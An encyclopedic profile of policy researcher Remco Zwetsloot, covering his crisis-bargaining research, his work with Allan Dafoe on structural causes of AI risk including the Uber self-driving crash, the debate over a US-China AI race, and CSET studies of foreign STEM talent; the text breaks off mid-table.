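# Remco Zwetsloot: his career and his work on AI risk, technical talent and government

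## Training in political science and the turn to AI, to 2018

Remco Zwetsloot is a policy researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI), national security and bringing technical expertise into government. He trained in political science and international relations at Oxford and Yale, and in 2019 joined the founding team of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. He later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technical specialists and funds their placement in US policy jobs. His early writing, much of it with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is about conflict between states and the risks of AI. From 2019 he wrote mostly about the scientists and engineers the US depends on for its position in AI.

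| Period | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| To 2018 | Yale and Oxford | Graduate student and research assistant |
| 2018 | OpenAI | Policy analyst, on contract for a few months |
| 2019 to 2021 | CSET | Research fellow |
| 2019 to at least 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford | Doctoral scholar and research affiliate, alongside his other posts |
| From late 2021 | Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank | Trustee fellow |
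| From 2022 | Horizon | Co-founder and executive director |

Most of this outline is based on CSIS's announcement of his appointment (2021). The years for OpenAI and Horizon come from *Remco Zwetsloot*, a page in The Org's business directory.

### Degrees and an unresolved doctorate

CSET lists his degrees as a bachelor's in social science from University College Roosevelt (a liberal arts college in the Netherlands), an MPhil in international relations from Oxford, and an MPhil in political science from Yale. The MPhil is a master's degree, though Yale usually awards it to doctoral students on their way to the PhD.

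It is less clear whether he finished a doctorate, because the accounts conflict. His author page on Lawfare, a national security site, describes him as a doctoral student in political science at Yale and a research fellow at Georgetown, which dates the description to 2019 or later. GovAI, the Oxford research group that Dafoe directed, reported that it had welcomed him in 2019 as a DPhil (Oxford's name for the PhD) scholar. In October 2021 CSIS wrote that he was completing a PhD in international relations at Oxford. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that he had worked at OpenAI "after my PhD".

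He took the OpenAI job in 2018, three years before CSIS described his Oxford doctorate as unfinished, so "after my PhD" cannot mean that he already held that degree. The simplest reading is that he left Yale's doctoral programme with the MPhil, spent some months at OpenAI and then enrolled at Oxford. This is an inference, as no source describes the move. "After my PhD" would then be a loose reference to his years at Yale, in an interview that the Chronicle edited for length. The Org lists the Oxford DPhil as a degree he holds, but the page is weak evidence because it also places his CSIS fellowship at CSET and gives a different subject for his bachelor's degree. He was an Oxford doctoral student from 2019 until at least October 2021. None of these accounts gives a thesis title or a year of award, and it remains unconfirmed whether he completed the doctorate.

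### Resolve, and beliefs about beliefs

Zwetsloot's main academic paper, *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* (Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul, 2021), is unrelated to AI. It addresses an old question about war: what does a state gain in later disputes by standing firm in the current one? Dafoe and Zwetsloot circulated a working paper in 2017, and the published version, with Matthew Cebul of the University of Michigan as third author, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* four years later.

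In this literature, resolve is a state's or leader's willingness to stand firm in a dispute despite the risk and cost of war. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) explain in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that many scholars treat resolve as specific to a dispute, depending on the object at stake and the costs of fighting, while others treat it as an inherent quality of the actor. The difference matters for reputation because, if resolve depended only on the stakes of the moment, a state's conduct in one crisis would reveal little about its conduct in the next.

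Most discussion of reputation covers only how one state revises its view of another's resolve after seeing it stand firm. Dafoe and colleagues call this a first-order effect. They study higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe, such as what state A thinks state B thinks of A. Suppose that A and B both claim an island, and that some years ago B watched A refuse to back down in a quarrel with a third country.

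1. B's leaders conclude that A is more willing to fight than they had thought.
2. Pressing their claim to the island now looks more dangerous to them, so they become readier to give way.
3. A's leaders know that B was watching, and expect B to be readier to give way. Standing firm looks safer, so they grow firmer than they would otherwise have been.
4. B's leaders can foresee this. They raise their estimate of A's resolve again and become more cautious still, which A's leaders can foresee in turn.

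All the changes after A's original stand come from each side's reasoning about the other, not from anything that happens over the island. This is why the paper calls resolve "interdependent".

An example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, shows how the loop adds up. Suppose A's earlier stand by itself raises its resolve by 10 points, and each side loses half a point for every point the other is expected to gain, and gains half a point for every point the other is expected to lose. B then drops by 5 points, A rises by a further 2.5, B drops by another 1.25, and A rises by about 0.6. A's total gain settles at roughly 13.3 points, a quarter of it from higher-order beliefs. If each side reacts with strength r, between 0 and 1, the total gain is the first-order effect divided by (1 − r²), and the higher-order share is r². At r = 0.8, that share is 64 percent.

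The paper opens with a question from the political scientist Robert Jervis about whether both sides can have an image of high resolve at once, or whether one side's gain comes at the other's expense. By the same logic, if resolve is interdependent, one side's gain comes at least partly at the other's expense.

The loop also depends on each side being right about what the other believes. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A well-known tactic is to throw your steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this fails if the other driver wrongly thinks you have a spare wheel under the seat. If you don't know she thinks so, you give up the ability to swerve and gain nothing.

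Their historical case is the Cold War crisis over Berlin. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had deliberately exaggerated Soviet military strength, and American talk of a "missile gap" persuaded him that Washington believed him. He escalated on that assumption. US officials did not believe him, and they let him know by leaking intelligence to NATO units they knew Soviet agents had penetrated. Khrushchev backed down. He had understood the actual balance of forces but misjudged what the Americans thought it was.

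To measure how much such reasoning matters, the three authors ran a survey experiment, varying the details of a scenario across respondents and comparing their answers. The respondents were "quasi-elites", a sample meant to resemble real decision-makers more closely than the general public does. They found that states and leaders can acquire strong reputations for resolve, and that higher-order beliefs often account for a large part of the effect, between 40 and 70 percent in their setting. If the first-order and higher-order effects simply add up, the full effect of standing firm was about 1.7 to 3.3 times the first-order effect.

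The range may not hold in real crises, because it comes from one experimental setting. People answering a questionnaire risk nothing and have time to think about what each side expects of the other. A leader short of sleep and information may stop at the first step of that reasoning, or may go further than any respondent would. The paper supplements the survey with qualitative evidence, and the Berlin case shows a leader acting on a belief about the other side's beliefs. But one such case cannot show how often leaders do this or how much of their resolve it explains.

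### GovAI and the Yale bootcamp

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that as a doctoral student he was "not really working on technology issues" until he became convinced that AI might have a large effect on society and wanted to help make that effect good. He did not say what convinced him, but his co-author was building a research field on the subject at the time.

According to GovAI's own history, Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, when he was an associate professor at Oxford. It succeeded two earlier groups, one that started at Yale in 2016 and one at Oxford in 2017. GovAI studied how governments, companies and international institutions should handle AI. It was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on long-term risks, until it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Dafoe was its director in these years and wrote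 the research agenda that set out the field's open questions. GovAI's annual report for 2018 lists five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and includes a syllabus by Zwetsloot in the year's output. GovAI still listed him as an affiliate in 2020, after he had moved to Washington.

Zwetsloot's syllabus *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), a 19-page annotated reading list dated July, grew out of a two-week research bootcamp on arms control and arms races that he organised at Yale that May. Two participants, Will Hunt and Mojmir Stehlik, helped him compile the readings. Hunt later wrote with him at CSET about the semiconductor workforce. Zwetsloot wrote the syllabus for newcomers to both subjects, for AI people curious about international relations, and for people in international relations who wanted to work on AI, as he had recently begun to do.

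Its core is a set of concepts from the study of war and diplomacy, which he thought would carry over:

- Bargaining covers situations where both sides gain from a deal but disagree over which deal.
- Verification and enforcement concern whether each side can see that the other is keeping an agreement, and punish it if not.
- Signalling and perception concern how states make their messages credible and how others read them.
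- Deterrence and assurance pull against each other: a state wants to look resolved, but if its aims look unlimited, talks may collapse.
- The offense-defense balance is the idea that some technologies favour the attacker and others the defender, with cooperation harder when attackers have the edge.
- Norms, institutions and regimes are the forms that cooperation can take, from informal habits to interlocking treaties.

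These readings clearly overlap with the paper on resolve. Zwetsloot acknowledges that almost none of them mention AI, but he considers them relevant if gaining the benefits of AI and avoiding its catastrophic risks will take international cooperation. A reader who thinks that companies or national regulators can manage those risks alone has less reason to start by reading about Cold War treaties.

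The notes between the readings contain most of his own thinking, and much of it concerns where the old theories might not apply to AI. In a conventional arms race, weapons make a country safer but take money from other things its people want. AI investment can earn commercial returns, so at least some uses may not involve this trade-off, which would also weaken one of the usual motives for arms control, saving money. If rivals can quickly copy an innovation, there is less reason to fund it, but the race may also be closer because no one gets far ahead. He also notes that a state might attack a rival to stop it from gaining a capability, but says this risk is probably distant.

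He was wary of analogies. He thought that comparing AI to electricity taught little, but that comparing the verification problems of a particular AI application with those of biotechnology could be productive. Nuclear weapons, the most obvious precedent for arms control, differ from AI in how compliance can be checked. Biotechnology is closer to AI because there are few barriers to developing or using it, but its regulation could build on existing rules on biological weapons, and AI had no equivalent.

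The literature on AI itself was thin in 2018. Zwetsloot noted that the phrase "arms race" was widely used, but that there was little research on what might cause such a race, what its consequences would be, or whether one was under way. He returned to the theme that year in *Foreign Affairs*, where he, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding reviewed Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*. The review's title referred to "the dangers of zero-sum thinking" between the United States and China.

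He acknowledged that the syllabus left out international economic competition, domestic industrial policy, most of domestic politics, and the long-term governance of AI between states. The readings also leaned heavily towards Western perspectives. Much of his later work, on immigration and the technology workforce, fell within the first two omitted topics.

### OpenAI

In 2018 Zwetsloot also spent a few months at OpenAI, then a machine learning research laboratory. CSIS gives his title there as policy analyst, and he has described himself as a contractor. Neither account describes what he worked on. "I always wanted to do policy," he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. By early 2019 he was at Georgetown, and he and Dafoe were applying ways of thinking from international relations theory to the risks of AI.

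## Structural causes of AI risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short Lawfare article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticised the way most analysts then divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to do harm, for example by making realistic fake videos to disrupt politics. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system does harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone.

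They object that the ideas of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. The usual remedies also apply to that step: ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. But the chain is often much longer. They argue that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same, because the incentives behind that behaviour would remain. They call the study of those incentives a structural perspective, after the distinction social scientists draw between structure and agency.

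"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" compares AI risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten skiers cross a slope and each has a 20 percent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of at least one avalanche is 89 percent. Keeping one skier at home lowers it only to 87 percent. Making the slope safer, so that each skier's chance falls to 10 percent, lowers it to 65 percent. With only two skiers, keeping one at home cuts the risk from 36 percent to 20 percent. The argument for looking at structure is therefore strongest where many actors could do the damage, or where someone else would replace anyone who held back.

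Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as a historical illustration. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause the war and to widen it. Armies moved by rail on interlocking schedules, so governments had to decide quickly and mobilise either completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet they left leaders with less time and fewer options. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. The interpretation fits best if the war resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. If some government wanted war in 1914, or was ready to accept it, the timetables explain the speed of the escalation better than they explain the decision to fight. The example shows how a technology could cause harm without malfunctioning or being misused, but it is weak evidence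 that this has happened.

### How AI could change incentives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe first asked whether AI could push decision-makers, even competent and well-meaning ones, towards costly or risky choices. Their clearest example was nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still fire after absorbing a first attack. By using AI to collect and process data, a rival might be able to track submarines, missiles and command systems that used to be safe. A state that feared losing them would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would then have raised the risk of war, even if it played no part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this was.

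Cyber operations could follow the same pattern. Many analysts worried that AI would help attackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into each other's networks in advance and to escalate quickly. This is a form of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to others. The idea was familiar to anyone with Zwetsloot's training in international relations, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) had applied it to AI on the same site three months earlier.

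The remaining examples are economic and social. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, it favours big companies and may lead to monopoly. AI may also make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, and easier to collect and sell personal data. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how each harm could arise, but do not estimate how likely or large it would be.

### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask whether existing incentives cause AI risks, including some that look like simple accidents. They discuss a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one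 would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

Nine months after the article, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

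| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The human operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

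The commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right. The car detected Herzberg early, as the article had said, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path.

Uber's software delayed hard braking for a second, and after that would not brake hard if a crash was already unavoidable. Uber told investigators that the delay was meant to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off whenever the car drove itself because, according to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way of prioritising one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The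 simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

These technical reasons are compatible with the motive in the Lawfare article, since a car that brakes for no reason also looks bad. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could stay on.

The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This finding is compatible with the structural account. A change in one person's behaviour could have saved Herzberg, but it would have done much less to reduce the risk of such crashes, because people are very poor at monitoring automation that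 rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars.

The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted Arizona's oversight of testing. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019). This is very close to the article's argument. The report gives less support to the idea that market competition was to blame, because the board's list of causes does not mention rival firms. The list is mostly about mismanagement at Uber, which had no safety division, and about Arizona, which did not require an application before testing.

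### Two recommendations

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that, within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change incentives through regulation and liability. In practice, the biggest obstacle was that regulators lacked resources and competence. The NTSB wanted regulation of this kind, with federal regulators requiring safety self-assessments from companies testing automated vehicles and Arizona approving tests in advance.

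The problem is harder between countries because they have no authority above them. The article quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". A government can feel that it has to deploy a system even when it knows the system is accident-prone.

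AI policy groups already included engineers, ethicists and experts on biotechnology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended adding social scientists and historians, who study how war or segregation can come about without anyone intending it. They also wanted more work on shared norms and institutions, because no company or country can remove a competitive pressure by acting alone. They said the parties would have to understand the problem in much the same way, agree on what is off limits, have the technology to check compliance, and have enough political power to punish anyone who broke the rules. As precedents, they cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which they said had held off destabilising effects "at least for a while".

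### Objections to the categories

Some readers took "structural risk" to be a third kind of risk, alongside accident and misuse. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, lists all three together and cites the Lawfare article for structural risks.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, draws on a talk by Zwetsloot. Its main point is that structure is a perspective that can be applied to any risk. For example, researchers may release a language model to gain reputation, and others may then use it to spread misinformation. This is misuse with a structural cause. Asking what proportion of AI risk is structural therefore makes little sense. Better questions are how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures would.

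The post's author later doubted that the sorting was useful at all. The author wrote in the comments that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three. Labelling each risk by whichever is "mostly" responsible seemed unclear and unnecessary to the author.

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) attacked the original division of AI risk into accidents and misuse in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks "accident" suggests an unpredictable event and so absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result. In his view, an AI catastrophe would likely come from somewhat selfish people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit, and neither term describes this. Krueger recommended the *Clarifications* post as a primer, but he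 also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, a type of claim the post discourages.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people do assign blame for accidents, and gave the example of Boeing and the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural", rather than "accident", implied that nobody in particular was at fault. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, defended a narrower distinction between an AI that kills people against its makers' wishes and one that kills because its makers wanted it to. He said newcomers tend to assume that any warning is about the second, so there has to be a way to name the first. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything, since two sides in a war could each use AI as intended and together wipe out humanity.

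Much of this dispute is about the connotations of words, but Shah's point affects the structural perspective itself. Explaining why people made a dangerous choice does not settle whether they should be held responsible for it. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post suggested using the law's scale, from intent through recklessness and negligence to accident, with "accident" reserved for what nobody could have been expected to foresee. On that scale, the Uber crash was hardly an accident. The NTSB does not assign blame, but it said that a company testing in a city should anticipate people crossing outside crosswalks.

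### Use in 2025 and 2026

A similar idea appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed skilled people at most mental tasks. Dafoe, by then at the company, is a co-author. The paper lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This is nearly the test that Dafoe and Zwetsloot proposed in 2019. However, the paper also says that the four areas overlap and are "not a categorization", so structural risk is not quite a separate class here either.

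Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of the plan's scope. Such risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. Shah and colleagues still expect some of their technical work to help, because regulators could set requirements for models once developers know how to train models to meet them. Technical work can also reduce one kind of risk while increasing another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and that good governance is essential for reducing that risk.

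Other recent work treats competition as making many risks worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes race dynamics as an amplifier that does not depend on any one failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that competitive pressure tends to work through other mechanisms instead of starting a disaster by itself. It adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable products can improve it. The Lawfare article's account of Uber omits this point.

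*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats "competitive dynamics" as one of 24 separate risks, an approach the *Clarifications* post advises against. In a three-round survey in late 2025, 272 experts rated the severity of each risk, and competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average, 3.49 out of 5. If no new safeguards were added, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, five risks were above 10 percent and competitive dynamics was not among them, so the panel seems to have thought that competitive pressure could be reduced. The figures are averages of opinion, and the categories overlap. If a company rushed out a dangerous system to beat a rival, the result could count under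 either competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) looks at structural causes within companies. It draws on three past technological disasters to argue that AI developers can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. The Uber case only partly fits this argument, because many of the safety processes were missing there.

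### Whether AI is a race

The competition that worried Zwetsloot most at this time was between the United States and China. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 essay for Foreign Affairs, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding disputed Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI. Lee, a venture capitalist who had led Google China, believed that China would benefit because the main discoveries had been made and data now mattered more than top researchers.

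The three reviewers replied that deep learning, the method behind recent progress, had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations that were continuing, so fundamental research would continue to matter. Data is mostly useful for the specific problem it comes from, so knowing which news stories Chinese consumers will read does little for military power. They also thought Lee was too impressed by state funding. China's $150 billion semiconductor fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

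They worried that a government that overestimates a rival and thinks it is losing might deploy accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous capabilities by mistake. Lee had also warned against zero-sum thinking, but they thought his warning came too late in the book to offset its tone. Their worry about exaggerated estimates resembles Zwetsloot's work on crisis bargaining, where what each side believes about the other can drive a dispute as much as the facts do.

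People who do see a race start with what the winner would gain. In its 2025 action plan, "Winning the AI Race", the Trump administration promised overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country dominates the technology, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. If that is right, a country that slows down for safety hands those advantages to its rival. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called export controls essential to slowing China and ensuring that the United States wins, as Fortune (2026) reported in an article critical of the idea. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the kind of agreement that Zwetsloot and Dafoe hoped for. They stress that AI can greatly amplify a state's power, which is why states are investing heavily in it.

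The structural perspective also predicts that rivals will feel forced to compete, so it does not refute this position. The two sides differ on how long a lead would last and on whether the dangers are shared. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that structural risks are collective, so even competitors can gain by reducing them together. That argument is weaker if one competitor expects a decisive and permanent advantage, or cannot check whether the other is keeping an agreement. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, accept that there is competition but count at least five races, including one to put AI to use across the economy. They argue that being first to the most advanced systems would not be enough to win. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, challenges the zero-sum framing altogether.

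In their 2018 essay, Zwetsloot and his co-authors recommended funding basic research and acting against illicit technology transfer. They never argued that the United States should stop competing. CSET, which Zwetsloot joined soon after the essay, is among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's efforts to stay ahead of China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That claim is about CSET, not Zwetsloot, whose own case for competing with China was about attracting and keeping talent.

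## Foreign talent and the US lead in AI: CSET and CSIS, 2019 to 2022

Zwetsloot developed that case at CSET, which opened in January 2019 with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as its main funder. He was on the founding team, started its research on the AI and semiconductor workforce, and led analysts who produced more than a dozen reports, according to CSIS.

In all of these reports, Zwetsloot argued that the United States leads in AI and chips partly because foreign students come for graduate degrees and want to stay. Visa limits and broad bans on Chinese students would therefore harm the country more than they protected it. He had warned against zero-sum thinking about China in 2018, but he counted China's loss of talent as a further benefit to the United States.

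The first report in the series, *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019), recommended immigration reform for the short term and more spending on education and research for the long term. Training more Americans would take time because universities lacked teachers. At Berkeley, applications to the doctoral programme in electrical engineering and computer science rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, while the entering class grew only from 10 to 38. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold also acknowledged that nobody knew the size of the AI workforce. Estimates ran from 22,000 to more than 700,000 people, depending on who counted as an expert. Much of the later work concerned people with doctorates, for whom there was better data.

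Zwetsloot's main co-author on immigration policy was Zachary Arnold, a lawyer by training. Tina Huang was first author of a study of startup founders, and Catherine Aiken was first author of a survey of AI graduates. James Dunham, a data scientist, worked on that survey and on studies of how many graduates stay. Jacob Feldgoise helped estimate how many Chinese students there were and what they planned to do, Will Hunt wrote about chip workers, and Emily Weinstein worked on a comparison of Chinese and American doctorates.

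### How many graduates stay

For *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), Zwetsloot and his co-authors collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of US universities. About 90 percent of the international graduates took a job in the US, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The rate was above 90 percent for graduates from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and around 75 percent for Europeans. Fewer than one in five of those who left went to China.

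This was strong evidence against the belief that America was training China's top AI researchers, but it covered a small share of foreign students. US universities were graduating about 44,000 international master's students and 3,000 PhDs a year in AI-related fields. No government survey tracked where the master's graduates went, and Zwetsloot repeatedly asked for one. O'Brien (2024) later found that three-quarters of international PhD graduates stay in the US long-term, compared with half of those with master's degrees and fewer than one in five with bachelor's degrees. Those figures are not specific to AI or China, but they suggest that the stay rate for PhDs is a poor guide to the rates for other graduates.

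Two further studies covered all of STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), not only AI. In *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates*, Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham (2020) used an annual government census in which new PhDs report their plans. They found little evidence that the United States was becoming less attractive to international students in general or to Chinese students.

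Plans can change, so *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) checked where graduates actually lived. It used the National Science Foundation's 2017 survey of people with US doctorates, which sampled about 125,000 of them.

| Nationality | STEM PhDs from US universities, 2000–2015 | Still in the US in February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | About 55,000 | 90% |
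| Indian | About 28,000 | 87% |
| All others | About 95,000 | 66% |
| Total | About 178,000 | 77% |

Without the Chinese and Indian graduates, the stay rate would have been 66 percent, and the United States would have kept fewer than half as many people. Stay rates also moved with the economy, falling after the dot-com crash and again after the 2008 recession. Corrigan and his co-authors had wanted to use the 2019 survey, but they used the 2017 survey because graduates living abroad had been less likely to answer the newer one. The two surveys gave almost the same overall rate.

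Zwetsloot argued from this work that stay rates were high and steady, but that immigration obstacles and foreign competition put them at risk. The obstacles had been growing for two decades without any visible effect on the rates, which could be a reason to doubt his warning, but the effect may be slow to appear. No country's citizens can receive more than 7 percent of the green cards (permanent residence permits) issued in a year, and one projection put the wait for new Indian applicants at more than 80 years. But everyone in the Indian queue in 2021 had applied in 2010 or later, so a 2017 survey could show little about how such a wait affects people's decisions.

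### Why people stay or leave

*Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey of 254 people who had earned PhDs from leading US AI programmes in the previous ten years. Of these, 83 percent worked in the United States and only 43 people had left. Among those who had left, 60 percent called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant to their decision, 57 percent said the same of family, and 33 percent, or about 14 people, said the same of the US immigration system.

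Among non-citizens working in the United States, 60 percent reported significant immigration difficulties, compared with 12 percent of non-citizens working elsewhere. The second group had only 24 people, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. More than three-quarters of those with difficulties in the United States said the difficulties made them more likely to leave.

Zwetsloot also worked with Dafoe and others from GovAI on *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), a survey that included researchers without American degrees. In autumn 2019, they contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, and 524 completed the survey. Of those living outside the United States, 58 percent saw at least a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. Britain came next with 35 percent, then Canada with 28 percent. China attracted few researchers overall,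 but 53 percent of those with a Chinese undergraduate degree said they might move there.

If everyone in the 58 percent had exactly a one-in-four chance of moving, only about 15 percent of the researchers abroad would be expected to move. The survey is therefore better evidence of how countries rank than of how many people will come. In the same survey, 69 percent of researchers living in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there, compared with 44 percent in Britain and 29 percent in Canada.

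### Startup founders and chip engineers

*Most of America's "Most Promising" AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders* (Huang, Arnold and Zwetsloot, 2020) examined the backgrounds of the 125 founders of the 50 companies on a 2019 Forbes list. Thirty-three of the companies, or 66 percent, had at least one immigrant founder. Nearly three-quarters of the immigrant founders had first come to the United States to study.

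The 66 percent figure includes companies with only one immigrant among several founders. Immigrants made up 42 percent of the founders themselves, though the true share may be a little higher, since the researchers counted 13 people as native-born whose early histories were not documented. The study cannot show how many of the companies would have existed without immigrant founders. Those founders got through a system with no visa designed for them. One had to leave for Canada after failing to get an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, and came back years later to start a company that made the list.

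Later counts are similar. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 25 of the 42 US companies on the 2025 list, or 60 percent, had immigrant founders, according to Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025). NFAP's *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies* (2026) includes Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies with an immigrant founder.

The evidence on the chip industry fit Zwetsloot's position less well. *The Chipmakers* (Hunt and Zwetsloot, 2020) combined six datasets and estimated that about 40 percent of high-skilled workers in the US semiconductor industry came from abroad, with India the largest source and China second. Since 1990, the number of international students in the graduate programmes that feed the industry had risen from 50,000 to 140,000, while the number of American students had stayed at around 90,000.

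But Hunt and Zwetsloot also described how Taiwan built its own industry with engineers who came home. Much of what chip engineers know isn't written down, and they learn it on the job from experienced colleagues. Morris Chang worked at Texas Instruments for 25 years before he returned to Taiwan and founded TSMC, now the leading contract chipmaker. In 1998, returnees from the United States had founded 109 of the 222 firms in Taiwan's main science park. A few very good returnees can matter more than thousands of graduates who stay, so a high stay rate is only partly reassuring. Hunt and Zwetsloot acknowledged this risk but saw no sign of a large flow back to China.

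### The comparison of doctorates

In *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021), Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues projected that Chinese universities would award about 77,000 STEM doctorates in 2025 and American universities about 40,000.

The researchers projected China's STEM doctorates from the number of students who had entered doctoral programmes six years earlier. About 93 doctorates followed for every 100 entrants, so the 83,134 students admitted in 2019 would produce 77,179 graduates in 2025. Because the United States publishes no equivalent count of entrants, the researchers assumed that the number of US doctorates would grow by 2.85 percent a year, in line with recent enrolment.

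The size of the gap depends on which subjects count:

| Subjects | US, 2019 | China, 2019 | US, 2025 (projected) | China, 2025 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM with health sciences | 33,759 | 49,498 | 39,959 | 77,179 |
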